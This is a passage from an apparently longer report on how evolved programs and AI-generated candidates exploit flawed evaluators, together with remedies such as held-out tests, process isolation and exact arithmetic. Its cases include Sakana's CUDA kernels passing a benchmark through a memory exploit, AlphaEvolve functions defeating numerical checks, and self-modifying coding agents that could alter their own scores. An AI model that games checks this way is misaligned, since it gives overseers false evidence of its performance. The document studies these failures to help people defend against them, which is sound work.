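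If an opponent stored every square in a rectangle covering all the moves so far, a move 100,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically would require storing about ten billion squares, far more than a 1997 computer could hold. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have needed one more entry. The wins counted under the tournament's rules, but they were evidence of how the other students had stored the board, and almost no evidence of how well the network played.

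### Language models as a source of variants

Older systems make variants by editing programs at random, and most of these edits break the program. In newer systems, a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code, writes the variants. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve shows the language model some of the better programs so far, along with any advice from the user, and asks for changed versions. An evaluator, usually code the user wrote, runs each new program and returns a score. The higher-scoring programs become the basis for the next round.

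Selection works as it did in GenProg, but the variants are more capable. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines using a few thousand samples from the language model. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. This added capability probably makes weaknesses in the scoring code easier to exploit. Random edits would almost never produce an exploit that needs twenty coordinated lines, but a language model can write that many working lines at once.

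### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. The kernels are written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for these chips. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) claimed a median speed-up of 1.34 times over the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, across 250 tasks. They also claimed speed-ups of 381 times on instance normalization and 147 times on multiplying lower triangular matrices. They released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset.

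The tasks came from a benchmark called KernelBench. Its scoring code runs a kernel on random inputs, compares the outputs with those of the PyTorch version and measures the elapsed time (Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, *KernelBench*). A kernel that passes the comparison without doing the computation therefore appears extremely fast.

People outside the company found the fault within days. Sakana's post of 22 February, copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), credits readers, including one who posts as main_horse, with testing the kernels and discovering the problem. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's news report *Sakana walks back claims*. The report also quotes Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, who found a subtle mistake in the code. He added that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and that the wildly different results should have made the company stop and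 think.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana acknowledged a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which had allowed some kernels to avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one exploit of this type, in which the kernel does nothing. The scoring code has already computed the correct answer with PyTorch and released the memory that held it. If the computer assigns the same memory to the kernel's output, the correct answer is already there.

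The Stanford group also lists kernels that call existing library routines instead of implementing the computation, and programs that contain a real kernel but never run it. Both return correct answers, which is enough for anyone who only wants the right output, but they would mislead anyone testing whether a language model can write fast kernels.

Sakana's researchers returned to the subject in September with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a loop that shows language models up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for eight new ones. Other language models screen the proposals, and the best four run on a graphics processor. The average speed-up was 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when the researchers excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

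Two of the excluded tasks show that a false speed-up does not require a wrong answer:

- One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch version carries out the full multiplication, zeros included, and the evolved kernel just scales each row. The kernel is about 51 times faster than a baseline that no careful programmer would have used.
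- Another task includes a softmax, which turns a set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Here the set contains a single number, so its share is always 1. The steps after the softmax turn that 1 into another fixed number, so the final output never depends on the input. The evolved kernel writes this fixed number into its output and appears nearly 124 times faster. Its code still contains the loops for the earlier calculation, but nothing uses their result, so a compiler is free to skip them.

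Outliers like these can dominate an average. If 3.13 is a simple mean over 200 tasks and includes both kernels, together they contribute 0.87 of it.

The filter flagged outputs that stayed within 0.01 of zero, barely varied between random seeds, were nearly uniform or hardly responded to the input. It also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to identify inefficient PyTorch baselines. The list of compromised tasks includes close to 90 of the 200, most of them because of inefficient baselines. The research organisation METR had earlier found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. Both figures count flawed tasks, not the share of evolved kernels that exploited them. The figure of 1.49 also depends on which baselines the language model classed as inefficient, so a stricter or more lenient standard would have produced a different average.

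Some of the February claims may still hold. The median of 1.34 is much less sensitive to outliers than a mean, and 1.49 on the cleaner tasks suggests that the method finds modest improvements. But the February and September figures use different measures and different sets of tasks, so the later figure does not confirm the earlier one. Multiplying lower triangular matrices, the source of the 147-fold claim, is on the list of tasks with inefficient baselines.

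In response, Lange and colleagues built a tougher benchmark that tests each task with several input sizes and starting states and measures time in more than one way. On this benchmark, the best evolved kernels were about 2.5 times faster than PyTorch.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents from a single starting agent. A coding agent is a program that gives a language model tools for running commands and editing files. The language model stays fixed, and the agents rewrite the code around it. A selected agent analyzes the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and implements it in a copy of itself. The copy then attempts a set of programming problems, and it joins an archive of possible parents if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be selected.

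After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on the SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 20.0% for the original. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but that comparison used only 50 problems. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% and the original solved 14.2%.

Chance and selection can explain the drop from 38.0% to 30.7% without an exploit. If an agent solves 30.7% of problems in the long run, its score on 50 problems has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The researchers picked the winner from dozens of agents, which favours agents that happened to do well on those 50 problems. Any evolutionary search with a noisy score has this bias, even when its scoring code is correct.

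Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the evolved agents relied on quirks of one benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about double the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%, a difference that could be largely due to chance if the test used a few hundred problems or fewer. The SWE-bench agent also outperformed the original when both used other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, it solved 59.5% of 200 problems, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

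These results make it unlikely that the SWE-bench gains depended mainly on a loophole in that benchmark. They are weaker evidence against a fault that both benchmarks share, because both score an agent by running tests on its code.

This design could also allow objective hacking, in which an agent increases its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The agents read their own evaluation logs before they change themselves, so details of the scoring can influence the next version. If part of the measurement depends on code that the agent may edit, the agent can change the measurement too. Zhang and colleagues warn that modifications that improve a benchmark score may introduce unwanted behaviour, and that repeated self-modification could amplify it. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.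 However, an agent could raise its score illegitimately without harming anything.

### AlphaEvolve and weak verifiers

A mathematical object either has a required property or does not, but evaluators often check the property only approximately, which candidates can exploit. Georgiev, Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which candidates exploited the set-up. They attribute it to some evaluators checking only selected points for a condition that must hold everywhere, and to others relying on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

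A small example shows how the first weakness arises. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

p(x) = (x − 0.5)(x − 0.6)

is zero at 0.5 and 0.6 and positive at the other points, so it passes. But at 0.55 it equals −0.0025. Checking every 0.01 would expose this function, but (x − 0.55)(x − 0.56) would pass the finer check.

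The clearest real case is the first problem the team attempted, which was to find a function f that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. For each shift t between 0 and 1, the overlap is the integral of f(x)f(x + t). The score is the smallest of these overlaps, divided by the square of the area under |f|. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411 and knew of functions that score about 0.37.

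The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and computed the integrals numerically, estimating each area from a finite number of values. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited this method and received impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues discovered the fault themselves and claimed no improvement on this problem. The proven limit made the fault easy to recognise, whereas an exploit that yielded 0.39 would have looked like a genuine advance.

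For a second attempt, they recommend step functions, which are constant on intervals of equal width. The overlap of a step function with its shifted copy changes linearly as the shift moves from one multiple of the width to the next, so the smallest overlap occurs at a multiple of the width or at the end of the range. The evaluator can therefore find it by computing a finite list of sums instead of estimating the integral. Using step functions, the team improved the known bounds on several related problems. In one, a function with 50,000 steps raised the best known value from 0.88922 to 0.961.

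On other problems, they strengthened the check. For one about the sign changes of functions, they wrote a fast evaluator in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, and a slower, more reliable one in rational arithmetic, which stores numbers as exact fractions. For another, they searched using values at a limited number of points, then rechecked the results on a denser set.

AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions that all touch a central sphere, beating the previous record of 592. The computer could only show that the spheres overlapped by a minute amount, so the team relied on a mathematical argument that an overlap this small can always be removed.

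### What the remedies catch and miss

The cases above call for different remedies. The table shows whether each remedy would have exposed each fault.

| Fault | Exact arithmetic | Formal proof | Held-out tests | Separate process | Human inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty list counts as sorted | No | Only if the specification requires the same numbers back | No, if they check only the order | No | Yes |
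| A program deletes the target files | No | Only if the specification covers file access | Yes, with fresh target files | Yes, if the program cannot reach the files | Yes |
| A kernel does nothing and old memory holds the answer | No | Yes | No, if PyTorch runs first in the same memory | Yes, if the answer never enters the kernel's memory | Yes |
| The correct answer never depends on the input | No | No, the kernel is correct | No | No | Yes, if somebody examines the task |
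| An irregular function defeats numerical integration | Yes, for suitable functions | Yes | Sometimes, with different sample points | No | Often, if the score is impossible |

**Exact and interval arithmetic.** Calculating with exact fractions removes rounding errors, but an evaluator that checks only selected points can still miss errors between those points. Interval arithmetic covers whole ranges by carrying a lower and an upper limit through every operation. In the example above, when x lies between 0.54 and 0.56, the first factor lies between 0.04 and 0.06 and the second between −0.06 and −0.04. Their product must lie between −0.0036 and −0.0016, so the function is negative throughout this range and the evaluator can reject it. The calculated limits are often much further apart than the true ones, and the evaluator then has to split the range into smaller pieces, which takes time. Neither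 method can detect that the experimenter specified the wrong condition to check.

**Formal proof.** A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks every logical step of a proof. AlphaEvolve found small sets of points in three-dimensional grids, with each set containing a line in every direction. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the sets' size and wrote a proof of it. The team compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes, and in one instance used a third system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

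A formal proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. A proof that GenProg's output is always sorted would be valid even for a program that returns an empty list. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the broader point that a reliable verifier gives strong grounds for belief, but only in fields that have one. Algorithms and proofs can be checked this way, but there is no comparable verifier for a claim that parasites tend to evolve or that cooperation spreads under certain conditions.

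Held-out tests, which play no part in selection, expose solutions that fit only the original inputs. When Lange and colleagues ran their evolved kernels on new input sizes, the kernels for two simpler operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex neural network block kept it. New inputs don't help if the new tests repeat the old mistake, as they would for the empty list. Held-out tests also lose their value once experimenters use them for selection. Ofria's organisms, for instance, adapted to his repaired test as they had to the original.

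The scoring code can run in **a separate process**, with memory and files that the candidate cannot change. This would have protected GenProg's target files, and it blocks the memory exploit if the candidate cannot access the correct answer. The scoring code can also measure elapsed time from outside the candidate's process. The isolation that Zhang and colleagues describe is mainly meant to protect the host computer from the agent, and an agent that cannot harm the host can still alter its own score if the scoring code is within its reach. A separate process does not stop a candidate from exploiting the test through its ordinary output, such as the empty list.

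People found the broken programs behind GenProg's perfect scores, the faulty CUDA kernels and the impossible functions by inspection. But reading Sakana's 30,000 kernels at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, so people tend to examine only the results that look suspicious. They may never check a false speed-up of 20%.

The start-up Wafer nearly missed a larger fault, a kernel that requested more shared memory than the chip allowed. Its engineers retested the kernel because the speed looked wrong, but it passed their existing checks again. It crashed only on a newer version of the system software, which rejected the request. The checks had already run each kernel several times to compare timings, but had discarded the outputs. The engineers added a check that the outputs agree between runs, which catches a kernel whose answers vary but not one that returns the same wrong answer every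 time.

Language models can do some of the code review. Lange and colleagues tuned three model-based reviewers, each on 30 kernels, half of them correct. The reviewers were 82% accurate for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors, where guessing would get about 50%. Screening proposals this way raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for the forward calculations of neural networks. This saves hardware time, but the reviewer for numerical errors misjudges about one kernel in four, so it cannot replace the hardware test. If a reviewer's output also decides which kernels survive, the reviewer becomes part of the scoring code, and selection will favour kernels that it wrongly accepts.

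## Evolved circuits and robots tested outside their original setting

Reading 30,000 kernels is impractical, but an experimenter can move an evolved solution to a different setting and check whether it still works. A swimmer that depends on an error in one simulator should fail in real water. The experimenter doesn't have to guess what the fault might be, so this test can expose faults that nobody has thought of. It requires a second setting, which is why the best evidence comes from circuits and robots. Lehman and colleagues count both as digital evolution because the genomes and the evolutionary algorithm are digital, even if the device is not.

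### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that evolved on a real chip in the mid-1990s, without simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to time intervals far longer than its cells' delays. Many people thought this would be impossible.

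For each genome, a computer configured the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order and measured the average output voltage. The fitness function rewarded the difference between the averages for the two frequencies. The measuring circuit responded slightly differently to each frequency, so a circuit that merely copied its input to its output got a small score, and evolution got stuck there. Thompson fixed this by making the weights on the two averages differ by about 0.7%, so that copying scored zero.

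With 50 genomes per generation and five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then ran a knockout test, in which a program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and kept the change if performance did not fall. Repeating this left 32 cells that could not be fixed without making the circuit worse, even though some of them had no wired path to the output. The most important of these unwired cells was in the bottom-right corner. Two working connections passed through it, but the output that Thompson fixed was not connected to anything, and fixing it still degraded performance severely. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through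 the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

The test also missed several cells near the top-left corner. Holding any one of them constant had too small an effect for the program to detect, but holding all of them constant noticeably worsened the circuit's performance. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to decide which of these cells mattered.

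He also changed the conditions around the finished circuit:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Chip at about 31 °C, as during evolution | Steady 0 V below 1.6 kHz and steady 5 V above 4.5 kHz |
| Heated to 43 °C with a light bulb | Brief drops to 0 V during the high tone |
| Cooled to 23.5 °C by opening the windows | Brief jumps to 5 V during the low tone |
| Same genome in another region of the chip | Fitness about 7% lower |

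The temperature had varied by about 5 °C in either direction during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Its performance deteriorated outside that range but did not collapse.

Thompson suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same model, because delays and capacitances vary slightly between chips. He reported a milder test, in which he moved the final population to a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back, its best circuit also lost fitness, but another member worked perfectly.

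Whether the original result is an artifact depends on the claim. The circuit does distinguish the two tones in its original corner of the chip, at least between about 26 and 36 °C. If the claim is that the design itself distinguishes them, anyone who loads the same 1,800 bits should get the same performance, but the bits did not perform the same even elsewhere on the same chip. The move strengthened a third claim, that a population can quickly adapt a circuit to new silicon.

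Thompson does not count the cells without wired connections as an artifact, because he wanted evolution to use whatever the silicon could do. But an engineer who published the wiring diagram as a full explanation of the circuit would be making the kind of mistake this report covers, by assuming that the choice of chip did not matter.

Thompson proposed making transfer between chips part of the fitness function. He would score each genome on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. He thought success likely but not certain, since ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions.

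### A radio and a short list of rules

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a similar experiment with ten transistors and a matrix of programmable switches that could connect them in any pattern. Layzell wanted circuits that oscillated steadily at 25 kHz without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so nearly all of them would score the same if selection were based on oscillation alone. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. A circuit earned further points if its frequency was close to the target and remained steady over 20 samples spanning two milliseconds.

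Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but the oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as the aerial. The radio signals stayed stable for two milliseconds, long enough for only 50 cycles at the target frequency.

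Such a circuit is worthless as an oscillator because it depends on a nearby computer for its signal. Bird and Layzell instead present it as a sensor that evolved without anyone planning one, and its dependence on nearby computers is the finding that supports this claim.

The real oscillators also depended on their particular transistors and on their surroundings. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, far outside the 1% margin that had counted as success. Some circuits stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when reloaded, with the iron on or off, but only if the program set the switches in the original order.

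In an earlier experiment, Layzell's circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had been their path to ground. He confirmed this by simulating a circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the circuit worked. When he simulated the 25 kHz oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit, they did not oscillate, so their mechanism remains unclear.

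Bird and Layzell argue that a new kind of sensor is practically impossible to evolve in simulation, because the programmer has to specify every interaction between an organism and its environment in advance. Programmers do specify these interactions in the code, but they do not always realise which ones they have specified. Ofria, for example, had not planned for his Avida organisms to recognise the fixed inputs of his test.

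Babak Hodjat's team used a system called EC-Star to evolve a suspiciously short set of rules for a multiplexer. This solution shows the same dependence on its setting, although it involves no hardware. A multiplexer uses some of its inputs as an address and outputs the data input at that address. Suppose there are four data inputs and each rule has the form "if these inputs have these values, output 0" or "output 1". A set of rules that works in any order needs at least eight rules, because each data input needs one rule for when it is 1 and another for when it is 0.

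If the system applies the first rule that fits, five rules are enough. Four rules output 1 when the selected input is 1, and a final rule outputs 0 in every other case. Moving the final rule to the top would make the output 0 every time. This simplified example is not the set that Hodjat's team evolved, but it shows why a short set of rules can be correct on every input and still depend on the program that runs it.

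It therefore still holds that these rules solve the problem in EC-Star, but the claim that the problem needs only this many rules holds only if it also states how the system orders them. Running the rules in a shuffled order would be an easy transfer test.

### Adding noise to what a robot should not rely on

Researchers often evolve a robot's controller in simulation and then load it into a real robot. They call any loss of performance in this transfer the reality gap. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey investigated whether random noise in the simulator reduces the gap. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, and based their simulator on measurements of its sensors and motors.

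Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers in simulation for a Khepera robot, either to avoid obstacles or to approach a lamp. For each task they did five runs with no noise, five with the amount of noise measured on the real robot and five with twice that amount. They then loaded the evolved controllers into the robot and subjectively scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match depended on the noise level and was very good when the simulation used the measured amount. They acknowledge that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate accurately than many other robots.

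Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulator needs to model only the few features the behaviour should depend on, such as how wheel speed responds to a motor signal. The programmer varies everything else at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on an accidental feature will therefore do well in some trials and badly in others, which lowers its score, an average over several trials.

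His example is a sensor that returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. A programmer writing a simulator has to choose a value and might make it 7 every time. Controllers evolved in the simulator could then rely on the 7, although the real sensor may return something else.

To see how the variation helps, suppose one controller relies on the sensor returning 7. It scores 1.0 when that happens and 0.2 otherwise, while an ordinary controller always scores 0.8. If the sensor always returns 7, selection favours the first controller. If it returns 7 in only one trial in five, the first controller averages 0.36 and loses. The two are equal when 7 appears in 75% of trials, so the exploit would still win if noise changed the reading only occasionally.

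Controllers must also tolerate errors in the features that the programmer does model, because no simulator reproduces them exactly. Jakobi tested his approach with deliberately crude simulators based on look-up tables. In one set of experiments, a Khepera robot performed a simple memory task. In another, a robot suspended from a gantry distinguished a triangle from a square under very noisy conditions and steered towards the triangle. In both, controllers that performed reliably in simulation also behaved robustly in reality.

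Jakobi says the hardest part is knowing what to vary, because accidental features are often subtle by-products of the modelling. For example, randomizing the time step might have prevented Cheney's soft robots from exploiting long steps, but only a programmer who already suspected the time step would have thought to vary it.

### Learning where a simulator fails

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, credit Jakobi with some success but object that he gave no general method for choosing what to randomise or how, and that these choices are especially hard for walking robots. They instead use a small number of trials on the real robot to learn which simulated behaviours can be trusted.

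One experiment measured the gap between simulation and reality on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers between 0 and 1 determined the whole gait, and fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the robot, where the standard deviation was 425 mm. The main problem was foot contact, since the simulator did not model slipping accurately. Unstable gaits made this worse because small errors affect them more.

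Gaits differed in only two numbers, so the researchers could map almost every possible gait. They ran 5,500 trials on the robot, which took more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks. The robot's map appeared to have a single important peak, which partly overlapped one of the simulated peaks. Gaits in the overlap looked much the same in simulation and on the robot, and covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was therefore reliable for some gaits and badly wrong for others.

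Nobody could afford 5,500 real trials for a more complex robot, so the transferability approach estimates the reliable region from about ten:

1. A population of 40 controllers evolves in simulation for 200 generations. Selection favours both a long simulated distance and a good predicted match with reality.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers run the controller that differs most from the others on the real robot. They measure how far its real path departs from its simulated path.
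3. The program predicts the match for every other controller as a weighted average of the measured ones. Controllers with the most similar simulated behaviour (distance, average body height and final heading) count most.
4. At the end, the researchers choose the controller with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted match exceeds a set threshold.

To see how the prediction works, suppose a new gait lies at distance 1 from a tested gait with a match of 0.9, and at distance 3 from one with a match of 0.1. If the weights fall with the square of the distance, the predicted match is

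(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.82.

Controllers from this method walked farther on the real robot than those from any of the alternatives, which included evolving on the robot itself with 20 trials and evolving in simulation, then making ten small adjustments on the robot. The method found good gaits that worked similarly in simulation and on the real robot, but it missed the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 mm in each. A second experiment, with a maze, gave similar results.

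Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting a simulator's failures is easier than building a better one, because a simple pattern may be enough. For instance, a limit on frequency could exclude fast movements like the twitching of Sims's swimmers without anyone identifying the numerical error behind them. But ten trials cannot cover every kind of behaviour. If an exploit resembles none of the tested gaits, the weighted average may still give it a good score, and only a trial on the robot would correct this.

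### Claims that transfer cannot test

A transfer can fail even when the code has no bug. The four-legged robot fell short mainly because the simulator simplified how feet slip, and a simulator can do that while following its specification. A transfer can also succeed when the fitness function is poorly chosen. Krcah's top-heavy poles were simulated with correct physics, so a real one might well somersault as the simulated one did.

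Transfer also tests only one evolved solution, whereas a claim about evolution usually concerns how often or why something evolves. If someone built one of Krcah's creatures with vestigial fins and it swam exactly as predicted, the fin would still be a by-product of Krcah's mutation routine, not evidence that useless organs tend to persist in evolution.

The organisms in Tierra and Avida cannot be tested outside their original setting, because their genomes are instructions for a virtual processor that exists only inside the platform. Installing Avida on another computer carries over the platform and most of its faults. Researchers can still test a result by changing parts of the platform, such as its arithmetic or the order in which it updates the organisms, or by rewriting the whole program. Adding Jakobi's kind of noise does not require hardware either, and researchers have added noise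 to the tags that agents use to recognise each other in a model of cooperation.

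## Rerunning a model with different arithmetic and step sizes

Anyone with a model's code can rerun it with different rounding or a shorter time step. These choices normally have nothing to do with the theory behind the model, so a result that changes with them is probably an artifact, unless the experimenter meant them to be part of the model.

### How rounding can kill an agent

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. With four decimal digits, for example, 7,654,321 becomes 7.654 × 10⁶. Computers use binary digits instead, and the common double-precision format keeps 53 of them, or about 16 decimal digits. A fraction can be stored exactly in binary only if it is a finite sum of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. This is true of 0.75, but 0.6 has endlessly repeating binary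 digits, as one third has in decimal, so the computer rounds it.

In *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?*, Izquierdo and Polhill (2006) give the example of an agent with 0.6 units of energy that spends 0.2 and then 0.4. The program removes any agent whose energy is below zero.

| Stage | Exact energy | Energy in double precision |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.59999999999999998 |
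| After spending 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.39999999999999997 |
| After spending 0.4 | 0 | −0.00000000000000006 |

The agent should survive with no energy left, but it dies. This small error matters because the program kills any agent whose energy is below zero. It would rarely matter if the program only reported the energy. Izquierdo and Polhill call such a test a knife-edge threshold, meaning a branching statement that compares a floating-point number with something and whose outcome creates a discontinuity. A line of code that turns negative numbers positive also branches at zero, but it is not a knife-edge threshold, because a tiny error in the input causes only a tiny error in the output. Evolutionary programs contain many knife-edge thresholds because they constantly determine which individuals die and which reproduce.

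Izquierdo and Polhill's demonstration model, *CharityWorld-JASSS*, shows how rounding can also produce a social pattern. Each agent on a square grid gives coins to its neighbours if it is richer than the neighbourhood average. If every agent starts with two coins worth 0.4, they all have 0.8 and nobody should give. But in double precision, eight copies of 0.8 add up to slightly less than 6.4, so an agent with eight neighbours calculates an average just below 0.8 and counts as rich. An agent in a corner, with three neighbours, calculates an average just above 0.8 and counts as poor. The agents pass coins around forever. With coins worth 0.5, or any multiple of it, they stop as they should. Someone who had tried only coins worth 0.4 might conclude that a preference for equality keeps agents giving forever.

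### Dividing every payoff by ten

Izquierdo and Polhill tested the effect on Robert Axelrod's 1986 evolutionary model of norms. Each agent inherits a boldness, which determines how readily it cheats, and a vengefulness, which determines how readily it punishes cheats. How many offspring it leaves depends on its total payoff, and one test is whether that total is at least one standard deviation above the population average. An agent just below this threshold leaves fewer offspring than one exactly on it.

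Dividing all the payoffs by 10 should not change the results, since the totals, the average and the standard deviation all shrink by the same factor. But it turns whole numbers such as 3 and −9 into 0.3 and −0.9, which binary fractions cannot represent exactly. Izquierdo and Polhill ran 1,000 pairs of simulations, using the same random seed within each pair, and the results differed within 999 pairs. When they multiplied the original payoffs by 10, which keeps them whole, the results did not differ within any of 1,000 pairs, so the fractions caused the differences, not the scaling.

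The distribution of outcomes, however, did not change noticeably. Axelrod was studying whether a norm against cheating would collapse. Izquierdo and Polhill compared 1,000 runs that avoided rounding errors with 1,000 that did not, and the norm collapsed in about the same proportion of both. They explain that rounding errors rarely cause a wrong decision unless all the agents have the same total, in which case the standard deviation should be exactly zero. A few agents then leave too many or too few offspring, which resembles a little extra mutation in a model that already has mutation.

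This is good evidence, but the comparison could easily miss a bias of one or two percentage points. If the norm collapses in about half the runs, the difference between two samples of 1,000 has a standard error of 2.2 points. Izquierdo and Polhill also found that the errors were somewhat biased, whereas mutation is random. Still, rounding does not seem to threaten Axelrod's statistical conclusion, which other researchers have disputed for different reasons. A paper that explained the history of a single run generation by generation would be much more vulnerable to rounding errors.

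### Ghost farmers and an evolving stock market

Rounding changed the overall outcome in FEARLUS, a model of land use. Its land managers own plots on a grid, choose a use for each plot every year and go bankrupt if their wealth falls below zero. Some managers choose at random, while others keep any use that made money. *The Ghost in the Model* (Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2003) describes a setting in which one use loses 0.6 units a year and the other earns 0.4. The managers who keep a profitable use should therefore take over, but random choosers survived in more runs than expected. Some acquired a second plot while still using their land at a loss.

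Polhill and colleagues traced one of these managers through the run. After fifteen good years and ten bad ones, its wealth should have been exactly zero, but the computer stored −2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The program therefore made the manager sell its plot for 10,000 units. Rounding erased the debt when the computer added the 10,000, leaving the manager with exactly enough to buy a plot. The programmer had assumed that a manager who had to sell could never afford to buy, which would be true with exact arithmetic. The manager acquired a neighbour's plot, but the program had already removed the manager from the list of those who farm and earn. It could no longer lose money, so it could not go bankrupt again.

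These "ghosts" would have misled anyone who saw only the population counts, because random choice would have seemed able to survive against a better strategy. When Polhill and colleagues ran the model with random choosers alone, the profitable land use gradually declined as ghosts accumulated, although the two land uses should have remained about equally common.

Errors probably have less effect in Axelrod's model because later selection and mutation can undo a mistaken birth. In the other model, a ghost stays until the run ends, so even rare errors add up.

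The number of potential ghosts also depends on the computer. Polhill and colleagues examined all 112,227 sequences of fifteen good and ten bad years in which a manager's wealth stays above zero until the last year. On a Sun workstation, 97,536 of them ended with an error that could create a ghost. In the journal version, Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts (2005) report only 27,144 on a Pentium 4. The count is lower because Intel processors can calculate with extra digits before rounding. Running the same code on a second type of machine is therefore an easy check, although matching results may both contain the same error.

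None of the published FEARLUS experiments had used the settings that produce ghosts. Izquierdo and Polhill later repeated those experiments with exact fractions, and in all 2,700 pairs of runs, the decisions were the same in both kinds of arithmetic.

Polhill and colleagues also tested the Artificial Stock Market, in which each agent uses a genetic algorithm to evolve rules for forecasting prices. They made two changes that should have had no effect. In one version they replaced (A − C)/B with A/B − C/B, and in the other they added up the agents' demand for shares in reverse order. The results of both versions eventually differed from the original's. In the 2005 tests, which recorded prices and trading volume to six decimal places, the first differences appeared at steps 1,926 and 2,007. Two programmers can therefore implement the same published equations correctly and still get different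 runs.

The statistical features that had made the model interesting, such as persistent volatility, seemed unaffected, but Polhill and colleagues checked this only by eye in 2003. Izquierdo and Polhill add that rounding significantly changes which forecasting rules the agents select. This was harmless in the original study, which only needed agents that learned to forecast, but it could undermine a study of how the rules evolve.

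Rounding can also make a model stop changing too early. In another model that Izquierdo and Polhill tested, two agents learn whether to cooperate. The agents made identical decisions in floating-point and exact arithmetic throughout 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each. But the probability of cooperation got stuck at 1 − 2⁻⁵² in floating-point arithmetic, whereas in exact arithmetic it never stops approaching 1. The floating-point simulation therefore gives the right decisions for those rounds but wrongly suggests that the agents eventually stop learning.

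### Remedies for rounding errors

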